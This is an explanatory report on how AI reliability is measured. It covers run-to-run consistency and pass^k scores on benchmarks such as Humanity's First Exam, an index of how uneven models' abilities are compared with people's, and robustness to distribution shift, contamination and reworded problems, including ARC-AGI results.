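Horace He and colleagues asked Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the team rewrote the arithmetic routines so that the results no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

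Both birthplaces are correct, so the answers differ only in wording. They are still consistent as defined here, because the definition concerns the quality of the result. Exact repetition also does not make a model reliable. If a model answers a question correctly on 60% of runs and an engineer removes all the randomness, it will answer that question correctly either every time or never. Across many such questions, the average may hardly change. The pass^k score would rise sharply, but only because the model would repeat every answer, including its mistakes. A small change in the wording of a question could still turn a right answer into a wrong one.

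### Humanity's First Exam

On November 24, 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark that applies pass^k to easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes 544 prompts that most people should be able to answer. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs without steam in the foreground of a picture. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The text-only prompts include simple arithmetic, basic physics and instructions that forbid the phrasing a model would naturally use.

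The team built a pilot set of 500 prompts from social-media posts showing elementary mistakes by new models, public lists of failures, and elementary exam questions, then sorted them into 23 narrow skills. Next it wrote new "seed" questions that had not appeared online. Each seed had to test a single skill, be simple to explain, and be solvable without expertise. It also needed "shock value", meaning that a failure by a leading model would look absurd.

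In May and June 2026, the team also ran each candidate seed question four times on each of five models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. It kept a question only if at least one model got it wrong at least once, which left 321 seeds. The finished exam has 136 families in 20 skills, and each family consists of a seed and three variants.

*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test made up of families of four prompts, which differ in wording, objects or layout but share the same logic. The testers sampled each prompt six times, and the models could not search the web or run code. The main score, family pass^4, is the share of families in which a model would get all 16 answers right, four for each prompt, so it measures both consistency and some robustness to rewording.

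This is a severe standard. If the team calculated the score with the *τ-bench* formula, one wrong answer among the 24 a model gave for a family would cut the model's credit for that family from 1 to 1/3.

The researchers tested 18 models. The top five answered between 96% and 98% of prompts correctly on single attempts. All five scored 100% on family pass@4, which requires success at least once, but they averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, which requires success every time.

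According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on family pass^4. GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon were next on single attempts, with 97.3% and 96.8%. On family pass^4, Google's flagship model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. Even the weakest model could solve nearly every family at least once, so its two family scores differed by about 80 percentage points, compared with 7.6 points for GPT-6.2 Astra.

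With only 136 families, small differences between models mean little. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the team estimated the uncertainty by drawing 10,000 random sets of families from the original 136. The team drew whole families because a model that fails one variant is more likely to fail the others. A rough calculation puts the margin of error on GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% at four or five percentage points either way.

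### Seeing and reasoning

Errors of visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. According to Rojas, mistakes about positions, directions or paths in a picture make up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects make up another 23%. The share of visual errors is high partly because 316 of the exam's 544 prompts include an image. Even so, prompts with images drew wrong answers at about twice the rate of text-only prompts, or more if some of the other 27% of errors also came from prompts with images.

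Kelly and colleagues found that giving models more time to reason before they answer helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. A likely explanation is that extra reasoning helps a model make better use of the information it has already taken in. A model that has to pick out the third letter of each word in a sentence, like a person doing the same task, will make fewer mistakes if it writes the letters down one at a time. But if it misreads a picture of four mugs as showing three, a longer chain of reasoning starts from the same error.

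Tools might help more than extra reasoning. Agents did far better on the rope-tangle puzzles by Zhang, Tao and colleagues when they could write and run their own image-analysis code. The First Exam didn't allow such code because its designers wanted to measure the model, not the software around it. A product that lets the model crop and enlarge pictures could be more reliable than the exam scores suggest.

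### Failures come in clusters

If a model had a 97% chance of answering each prompt correctly, and all 16 attempts at a family were independent, it would get all 16 right in 0.97^16, or 61%, of families. The top five models averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra was correct on 97.8% of single attempts, so the same calculation predicts 70%, but the model scored 92.4%.

Their failures must therefore be concentrated in a small number of families. An average of 97% means 0.48 wrong answers per 16 attempts. Since only 14.2% of families have any wrong answers, each of these has about 3.4 on average. If errors were independent, the average would be about 1.2 per affected family. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors are even more concentrated, with about 4.6 per affected family. In some ways this is better for users, because clustered errors are easier to work around, as when an airline's agent fails only on group bookings.

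Kelly and colleagues asked, among other things, whether models fail easy tasks because they lack an ability or because they don't use it every time. The top models' perfect scores on family pass@4 seem to favour the second explanation, since these models solved every family at least once. But a figure of 4.6 errors in 16 is hard to interpret. A model might get each of the four variants wrong about a quarter of the time, which would be erratic. Or it might almost always fail one variant and only occasionally fail the other three, which looks more like a missing ability, even though it could still pass that family on family pass@4.

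Success on some runs doesn't prove that a model has the ability being tested. Suppose a model can't count the mugs in a picture but can tell that there are three, four or five, and picks one of those numbers at random. It will be right a third of the time, and its chance of being right at least once in four attempts (pass@4) will be 1 − (2/3)^4, or about 80%. Its answers vary between runs because it can't count. Many visual failures may be of this kind, in which case making the model more consistent wouldn't help unless it also learned to see better.

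Taking the most common answer from several runs would help to distinguish occasional lapses, which voting can correct, from a persistent misreading, which voting makes slightly worse. A model that is right 90% of the time will get at least two out of three attempts right 97% of the time. If it is right only 40% of the time and its wrong answers agree, the majority will be right 35% of the time.

Both kinds of failure are common in agents. On the 507 business tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-5.2 succeeded on every run for 44 tasks and failed on every run for 77. On the other 386, about three-quarters of the total, it succeeded on some runs and failed on others. GPT-6 Astra was much more consistent. Its average success rate was 58.31%, and its pass^20 (the probability of succeeding on all of 20 runs) was 46.89%. If its chance of success had been 58% on every task, its pass^20 would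 have been close to zero. It must therefore have solved nearly half of the tasks on all or almost all runs and had a low success rate on most of the rest.

These differences can change which model is the better choice. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the business tasks at least once in 20 runs, the highest share of any model tested, but its pass^20 was only 17.60%. Claude Opus 5 had the best pass^20, at 47.53%. Kimi-K3 would suit a company that can check results cheaply and try again, whereas a company that gets only one attempt per customer would do better with Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success but second on pass^20, so a buyer looking only at the average would underrate it.

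A model can also be inconsistent on one kind of task and fail another kind every time. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) reports results from three attempts at each of its multi-stage data analysis tasks, which are labelled "go", "divert" or "stop". GLM-5.3-Flash got 15 of the 48 "go" tasks right on all three attempts and another 11 right on one or two, but it never got any of the 18 "divert" tasks right. GPT-6 Astra solved each "stop" task either on all three attempts or on none.

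A model may fail a task on every run because the task contains an error, such as a wrong answer key, that would make even a perfect agent fail. This is a concern with the customer-service tasks, since other researchers published corrected versions of the shop and airline sets in 2026. *SEATauBench* uses the corrected versions.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

The main limitation of the First Exam is how its designers chose the seeds. They discarded every question that all five panel models answered correctly on all four attempts, so the scores don't describe easy questions in general. If the models had a 5% chance of failing a question on each attempt, there was a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 attempts would fail and the question would be kept. For a question with a failure rate of one in 1,000, that chance was only 2%. Users ask many questions that models fail this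 rarely, and the top models presumably answer those correctly far more than 97% of the time.

Question selection may also have affected the ranking. Google and Anthropic each had two models on the panel and OpenAI had only one, so a question that exposed a weakness specific to Gemini or Claude had more chances to be included. This could have given OpenAI's models a small advantage, although the newer models may not share their predecessors' weaknesses.

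In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) distinguishes testing to discover faults from testing to assess reliability. A tester trying to discover faults should look wherever failures seem likely, but assessing reliability requires a sample that resembles what particular users will ask, even though it may reveal fewer new faults. By this distinction, the First Exam is mainly a search for faults. It is good evidence that the best models still get some very easy questions wrong on some runs, but an airline can't use its scores to predict how many refunds will go wrong.

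The comparison with people is also incomplete. The team kept only seeds that at least three of four human raters answered correctly, and Faisal gives the raters' average as 90.8% on a single attempt. The top models scored higher, at 96% to 98%, even though this filter favoured people. If the average covers the same seeds, one of the four raters must have been wrong on about 37% of them, and all four were right on only 63%. This is not a human pass^4, which would require the same person to answer the same question four times, and someone who remembered the first answer would probably repeat it. The exam therefore shows that models are not perfectly consistent on easy questions, but not that they are less consistent than people.

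The exam will probably become harder. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress by leading models over the preceding six months and invites the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong. The designers have kept 432 of the 544 prompts private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. New questions will keep the exam useful for finding faults. But contributors will again choose them for difficulty, so a lower score on a future version won't necessarily mean that models have become less reliable.

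## Evenness of ability across different tasks

Running a model repeatedly on one task measures its consistency on that task, but a perfectly consistent model can still be much better at some tasks than others. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness when the pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human one. A model can also have even abilities but be inconsistent, for example if it answers nine in ten questions correctly in every subject but fails on different questions in each run.

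The definition of jaggedness includes a comparison with people. Every system performs worse on some tasks than on others, but doing worse at long division than at addition doesn't make a model jagged, because people do too.

### From Moravec's paradox to the jagged frontier

In 1988 the robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He argued that perception and movement evolved so long ago that people do them without effort, even though they are complicated. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he believed it seems hard only because people have not yet mastered it.

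AI researchers often repeat "Moravec's paradox" as a rule about which tasks will be hard for machines. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested it. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, each rated for difficulty for people and for machines. But researchers take little interest in tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they necessarily fit the paradox. Narayanan adds that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until a breakthrough in about 2012.

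Some current evidence has the same weakness, since Google DeepMind's First Exam kept only easy questions that at least one model had failed. Narayanan's objection is a good reason not to base forecasts on the paradox, but it doesn't show that today's models are equally able across tasks. That depends on how each model scores on a fixed set of tests.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier" for the boundary of what AI can do. Two tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. The team randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. One task was to develop and market a new product, and the other was a brand strategy case that required combining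 a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes.

*Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, reports that on the product assignment, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. On the brand case, 84.5% of the consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the introduction. GPT-4 had processed the numbers correctly but missed a crucial point in the interviews, and consultants tended to accept its wrong conclusion.

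These figures come from people using a now-obsolete model on two assignments, a small sample of what consultants do. The more lasting finding is that experienced professionals could not tell which assignment the model would get wrong. In 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used the related phrase "jagged intelligence", which the experiment probably inspired, according to O'Toole (2026) in *Phrase*.

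### Calculating the jaggedness index

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed a way to express jaggedness as a number. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a set of tasks and a group of people. For each task, find the group's mean score (μ) and standard deviation (σ), which measures how widely people's scores spread around the mean.
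2. Convert the model's score x on each task into a z-score, z = (x − μ) / σ. This is the number of standard deviations by which the model beats the human mean or falls short of it.
3. Clip extreme z-scores to a limit, such as 3 and −3, so that one vastly superhuman result cannot swamp the others.
4. Calculate the standard deviation of the model's own z-scores. If there are n tasks and the model's mean z-score is z̄, the index is

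J = √( ((z₁ − z̄)² + … + (zₙ − z̄)²) / n )

The index runs from 0, which Morris and colleagues call perfectly smooth, up to the clipping limit. They illustrate it with two of Google's Gemini models and two tests: AIME 2025, a 15-question mathematics contest for strong secondary-school students, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from examples.

| | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
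|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 score | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| AIME 2025 z-score | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 score | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | 75% |
| ARC-AGI-1 z-score | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mean z-score | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| **Jaggedness index** | | | **1.50** | **0.91** |

For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score in mathematics is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5, or 1.99. With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two z-scores, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's index is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2, or about 1.50. The newer model is better at both tasks, but it improved much more on the visual puzzles, and its index is about 0.6 lower.

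### Full marks, no marks and missing tasks

A system that is one standard deviation below the human mean on every task gets an index of 0, the same as a system that is one standard deviation above it on every task. Morris and colleagues point this out and want people to read the index together with a model's "floor", its general level of ability across tasks.

The index gives odder results for extreme scores on the two tests in the example. Full marks on both would give z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57 and an index of 0.47, while zero on both would give z-scores of −1.78 and −2.82 and an index of 0.52. A perfect model and one that scores zero would therefore count as almost equally smooth, and both as smoother than Gemini 3 Pro.

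These limits also make the apparent trend weak evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already close to full marks in mathematics, where it could have gained at most another 0.51, compared with 2.59 on the visual puzzles, so almost any large improvement would have made the model look smoother. Morris and colleagues present the calculation only as an illustration and don't endorse the two benchmarks.

Adding a third task can raise or lower the index even though the model hasn't changed. If testers added a counting task on which Gemini 3 Pro was two standard deviations below the human mean, its index would rise from 0.91 to 1.76. If they instead added a second mathematics contest on which it did as well as on the first, the index would fall to 0.86. Morris and colleagues discuss several ways to choose the tasks. Lists of cognitive abilities usually have a manageable ten to twenty categories but may leave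 out skills that people lack. Lists of practical skills are easier to relate to a job but are much longer. O*NET, a US government database, has 232 work activities, and its European counterpart has about 14,000 skills.

The index also depends on which people the models are compared with. In the example, Morris and colleagues compare the models with experts on the mathematics test but with ordinary people on the visual puzzles. Most adults would probably score close to zero on AIME. Compared with them, both models would probably reach the clipping limit of 3 in mathematics, which would make their indices 2.01 and 1.26. The newer model would still look smoother, but both would look much more jagged than in the published example.

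### Uneven people

Morris and colleagues compare a model's abilities with those of a population rather than with an individual's. A model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people in general therefore counts as even, however much its raw scores vary. This is their reply to the objection that nobody is equally good at everything, so unevenness alone can hardly disqualify a model from general intelligence.

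This reply deals with tasks that everyone finds hard, but it sets an unusual standard for smoothness. A population's average has a z-score of zero on every task by definition, so its index is 0. Individual people have nonzero indices, because someone may be well above average with words and below average with shapes. It would be fairer to compare the model's index with those of individual people.

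Psychologists have measured a very similar unevenness in people's abilities. *Intraindividual Variability across Neuropsychological Tests* calculates the standard deviation of each person's 15 test scores, after adjusting for age. The average was 8.69 on a scale where the standard deviation between people is 10, which corresponds to a jaggedness index of about 0.87. People also differ a lot in how uneven their abilities are. Buczylowska and Petermann (2018), in *Intraindividual Variability in Executive Function Performance in Healthy Adults*, gave 444 adults six tests of planning, word-finding and similar skills. The gap between a person's best and worst results ranged from 0.47 to 5.20 on a standardised scale.

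The best data on models come from *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026), which tested six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 11 parts of a standard adult intelligence test. Psychologists designed the original test for people, so they did not pick its tasks because language models failed them. All six models got the top score of 19 for general knowledge and for remembering strings of digits, but only 1 for spotting what was missing from a picture, where the human average is 10.

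With a clipping limit of 3, Morris and colleagues' formula gives indices for these results from 2.2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 2.7 for GPT-4 Turbo. Even the least jagged of the six models was about two and a half times as uneven as the average person in the 15-score study. The ratio is rough because the models and the people took different tests, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

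Even so, a wide spread does not always indicate limited intelligence. Suppose a system scores half a standard deviation above the human mean on half of all tasks and three standard deviations above it on the rest. Its index is 1.25, but it is clearly more general than a system with even scores that is below average at everything. The evidence against generality is a very low score on something that most people can do. Morris and colleagues accept this by using the floor, not the index, to determine a system's level of AGI.

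Uneven ability still matters to anyone who has to predict what a system will do. People generalise from a colleague's strengths to their other abilities, and doing the same with an uneven model leads them to trust it too much. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that competent adults can compensate for their weak areas because they monitor their own performance, as when a student who gets a D after putting off studying starts working harder. A model that doesn't notice its own weak spots can't do this, so the same unevenness would do more harm in a model than in a person.

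### Whether models are becoming more even

No long series of jaggedness indices exists for leading models. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, from May 2026, describes the systematic study of jaggedness as still at an early stage. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues come closest to measuring a trend. They wrote nine harder tests of vocabulary, algebra, memory and visual reasoning, and gave them to six successive Gemini models. Two of the tests use the same algebra, one in words and the other in pictures.

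| Gemini model | Best test | Worst test | Gap (points) | Algebra in words | Algebra in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash | 95.7% | 28.9% | 66.8 | 46.2% | 30.8% |
| 1.5 Pro | 96.7% | 28.2% | 68.5 | 61.5% | 28.2% |
| 2.5 Flash | 98.4% | 53.1% | 45.3 | 87.2% | 69.2% |
| 2.5 Pro | 100% | 62.2% | 37.8 | 89.7% | 69.2% |
| 3.0 Flash | 100% | 69.4% | 30.6 | 94.9% | 92.3% |
| 3.1 Pro | 100% | 79.6% | 20.4 | 97.4% | 97.4% |

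The gap between the best and worst test scores fell by more than two-thirds. Part of this drop is a ceiling effect, because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored above 97% on seven of the nine tests and only the other two had much room to improve. The model's ability looks less even when mistakes are counted, since it made none on 72 memory questions but got 10 of 49 wrong when it had to spot what was missing from a picture.

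Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that this last skill has been "largely stagnant" and suggest a fundamental limit in how the models are built. That conclusion is hard to accept because the score in their own table rose from 53% to 80%, although with only 49 questions the margins of error are wide. The algebra results are better evidence that models' abilities are becoming more even. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 33 points lower on problems with pictures than on the same kind of problem without them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no such drop.

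Different models tend to have the same weak spots. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for a range of systems and finds that the systems differ in overall level but have much the same relative strengths and weaknesses. Factual memory, language and social understanding are among the strongest abilities, while planning actions and keeping track of hidden objects are among the weakest. A buyer who switches to a better model may therefore get higher scores on every ability but the same relative weaknesses.

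Benchmark scores can be closely correlated even though models are jagged, meaning much better at some tasks than others. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, so a model that ranks high on one usually ranks high on the others. But if every model were excellent at mathematics and poor at vision, and newer models were better at both, the correlation would be perfect and every model would still be jagged. Epoch AI also warns that comparing models released years apart raises the correlations.

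For the newest models, most of the evidence on unevenness in office and research work is personal experience. Ethan Mollick, who worked on the consultant experiment, tried Claude Fable 5.2 on several large projects in November 2026. He calls it "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing) and says its gaps are no longer simple errors. When he asked it to recreate a famously demanding literature course, the first version was accurate but joyless. It fixed each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but it had not noticed any of them itself. A research paper it wrote ran to 182 pages because it added a new analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything.

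Zvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes a similar gap in GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. Mollick's point about simple errors holds for the computer work he tried, but not for easy questions about pictures, which leading models still get wrong. A jaggedness index would also miss the gaps in taste and judgment that both writers describe, unless testers first measured how well people do on the same kind of work.

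## Robustness to unfamiliar and hostile inputs

A model that isn't robust can answer every test question correctly on every run, in every subject, and still fail in use because its users ask different questions. The questions may differ by accident, as when an airline starts taking refund requests by phone, or because someone deliberately looks for inputs that the model gets wrong.

### When the cases in use differ from the training cases

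Statisticians describe this with probability distributions. Let x be an input, such as a refund request, and y the correct response. The training data, and usually the test data, come from a distribution P over pairs of x and y. The cases in actual use come from a distribution Q. Distribution shift means that P and Q differ. The airline is affected by the model's average error under Q, but a test on data from P estimates its average error under P.

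A joint distribution is the product of two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) is how likely each response is to be the correct one for that input. Either can change.

Suppose a refund agent handles 98% of emails correctly but only 80% of transcribed phone calls. If 95% of the test cases are emails and the rest are calls, the agent scores 97.1%. If the airline then promotes its phone line and half of all requests arrive by phone, the agent's accuracy falls to 89%, although only the input distribution P(x) has changed and the agent and the refund rules are the same.

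The relation between input and answer changes if the airline extends free cancellation from 24 hours to 48. A passenger who cancels after 30 hours sends the same message as before, but the right answer is now yes. An agent that learned the old rule from past cases will refuse every such passenger, and training it on more cases from before the change won't help.

Unfamiliar and hostile inputs both tend to change over time. In a January 2026 newspaper column, *Greenland and the limits of Artificial General Intelligence*, Liu described asking several chatbots about the crisis then unfolding over Greenland. When Liu gave them a screenshot of the Wikipedia page on the crisis, every model replied that the page was fabricated. ChatGPT continued to answer that there was no real crisis even after Liu cited news reports. This is one person's anecdote about models that companies have since replaced,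 but it shows why such errors are hard to train away, since a model that treats absurd-looking screenshots as suspect will usually be right.

Malarkkan, Wang and Fu (2026), in *Vision*, measure fragility under distribution shift by the "invariance gap", the difference between a model's highest and lowest error across a set of environments. The refund agent has an error rate of 2% on emails and 20% on calls, so its gap is 18 points. An agent that was wrong half the time on both would have a gap of zero, so the gap means little without the error rates. Their training objective avoids this problem by minimizing the model's error in its worst environment.

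They also argue that no improvement to a model can make it robust to kinds of variation missing from its training data. This is plausible for a small model trained on one airline's records, but much harder to apply to a model trained on a large part of the internet, because nobody can easily say which kinds of variation are missing.

### What counts as unfamiliar

Researchers who train a classifier on a fixed collection of photographs know what is in the training data because they assembled it. Outsiders rarely know this about a large language model, since most developers don't publish their training data. Even with the full data, they would need a way to measure how far a new question is from the old ones, and there is no agreed measure. Almost any twenty-word sentence is new as an exact string, but few are meaningfully new. A refund request written as a sonnet is probably missing from the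 training data, though sonnets and refund requests are both common there. Whether it counts as unfamiliar depends on whether one compares strings, topics or the reasoning required.

Leaked test questions can let a model score well by recall, a problem researchers call contamination. People post benchmark questions online and discuss the answers, and those pages end up in training data. Developers can search for exact copies and remove them, but they can easily miss a translated or reworded copy.

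In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small Chinese model, the first 60% of the text of each question in MATH-500, a popular set of competition problems. The model reproduced the rest of the question word for word 54.6% of the time, but never did so for problems that appeared after its release.

To measure how much contamination inflates scores, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new school word problems in 2024 to match GSM8K, a widely used set from 2021. Some model families scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop, so contamination did not explain most of their success.

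Leaked answers cannot explain some recent successes, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude, because nobody had a proof before then. This is the best evidence that leading models do more than recall what they have read, though an airline can learn little from it about how a model will handle a new kind of passenger.

### Shortcuts and the straight line

The usual explanations of why models fail under distribution shift come from research in 2020 and 2021, mainly on image classifiers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. Its example is a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left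 or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but failed when the team moved the shapes, because it had learned to tell them apart by position instead of appearance.

Both rules fitted every training example, so the network had no evidence that relying on position was wrong, and position was easier to learn. More pictures of the same kind wouldn't have corrected the mistake, and a test set with the same layout wouldn't have revealed it.

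D'Amour and colleagues, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), studied the choice between rules that fit the data equally well. One of their examples is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person passes on the disease at a daily rate β and recovers at a daily rate γ, so early on the number of cases grows at the rate β − γ. If cases grow at a rate of 0.2 per day, β and γ could be 0.3 and 0.1, or 0.6 and 0.4. The early case counts would look the same, so a forecaster could not use them to choose between the two pairs. But about 30% of the population would be infected at the peak with the first pair, and about 6% with the second.

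D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. The copies' accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images and about 2.4 points on pixelated ones. A developer who picked one of the 50 by its test score would not have known how well it would handle pixelated images.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports more encouraging results. It plots the accuracy of many image classifiers on an original test against their accuracy on a shifted one, such as new photographs or satellite images from later years. When the axes were suitably rescaled, the points lay close to a straight line. Models that did better on the familiar test also did better on the unfamiliar one, largely regardless of how they were built. This relation broke down for some shifts,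 including tissue slides from different hospitals and some artificial kinds of image noise.

These results are compatible. The 50 copies had almost identical test scores, so the line can't be used to choose between them, while Miller and colleagues compared models whose scores were far apart. A much better test score is therefore good evidence of better performance under many natural shifts, but not of a small loss. Classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points on a new set of photographs that another team had collected using the original procedure, though their ranking hardly changed.

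### Changing the numbers in a word problem

Researchers can test whether language models rely on shortcuts by altering a known problem in ways that shouldn't matter. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with variable names and numbers, made 50 versions of each, and tested 25 models.

Most models did slightly worse on the new versions than on the originals. The difference was tiny for the best models. GPT-4o scored 95.2% on the original problems and averaged 94.9% on the new ones. When the team added two more conditions to the problems, GPT-4o fell to 88.0%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 94.0% with the added conditions, slightly higher than without them.

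Accuracy fell much more when an irrelevant remark was added to a problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Remarks like this lowered accuracy by 17.5 percentage points for o1-preview, about 32 for GPT-4o and about 65 for one small model. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating the steps of solutions in their training data rather than really reasoning.

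That conclusion goes further than the results. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models*, pointed out that many of the small drops were within the range of chance. For a model with a true accuracy of 95%, scores on sets of 100 questions have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. GPT-4o's scores across the 50 sets had a standard deviation of about 1.9. They also noted that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers, which makes the arithmetic harder. The kiwi result is too large for either explanation. But people also assume that a question mentions things for a reason, and pupils fall for trick questions. Without a human score on the same problems, it is hard to say how much worse the models were than people.

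Later tests used harder mathematics. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang, Guo and colleagues made two new versions of each of 279 competition problems. The original method still worked on the first version, but a small edit made it fail on the second. On the second version, o1-mini lost about 16 points and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13. Some of this loss occurred because the edited problems are harder. The more telling mistakes came from applying the old method to problems it no longer fitted.

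*Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) altered variables and constants in problems from the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for university students. These edits should leave the difficulty about the same, but o1-preview, the strongest of the 19 models tested, scored 41.9% on the original problems and 19.6 points lower on the altered ones, losing nearly half its score. Its drop on school problems had been about two points. One plausible explanation is that models rely most on remembered solutions when problems are near the limit of their ability, and that the effect shifts to harder problems as models improve.

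All of these models are obsolete. Humanity's First Exam tests current models on families of easy questions, each containing reworded variants. The best models still give at least one wrong answer in about one in seven families, though some of those errors come from inconsistency rather than the rewording.

### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI tests go beyond variants of known problems and aim for tasks where no earlier practice should help. They date from 2019, when Chollet proposed that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds for a typical puzzle in the first version and about five minutes in the second. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), from the foundation that runs the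 tests, describes the aim as puzzles that are "easy for humans, hard for AI", so AI systems' low scores on a new version are partly due to how the designers choose the puzzles.

Both versions are now close to solved. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first and 90.4% on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In the foundation's annual competition on the second version, the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, used open-source AI with no internet access, according to the press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. The foundation's website gives an average human score of 60% on the second version, but *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that it isn't clear which tasks that average covers.

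High scores on these puzzles do not prove that models can handle novelty. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think on puzzle files that store colours as numbers. The prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code, yet the model correctly wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. It had evidently learned from ARC data, though not necessarily from the private test puzzles. Even without those, a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on millions of them, so that the private puzzles are close to the training data.

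The third version, launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. The designers rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. To check that two games were different, they tested whether one program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. The 25 public games are easier than the other 110, most of which work differently, so practice on the public games should help less with the rest.

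Scores depend on efficiency. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI takes a actions, it gets

level score = (h / a)²

with a cap for levels where it is much quicker than people. An AI that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last a third.

| Model | When reported (2026) | Standard set-up | Reasoning kept between moves |
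|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
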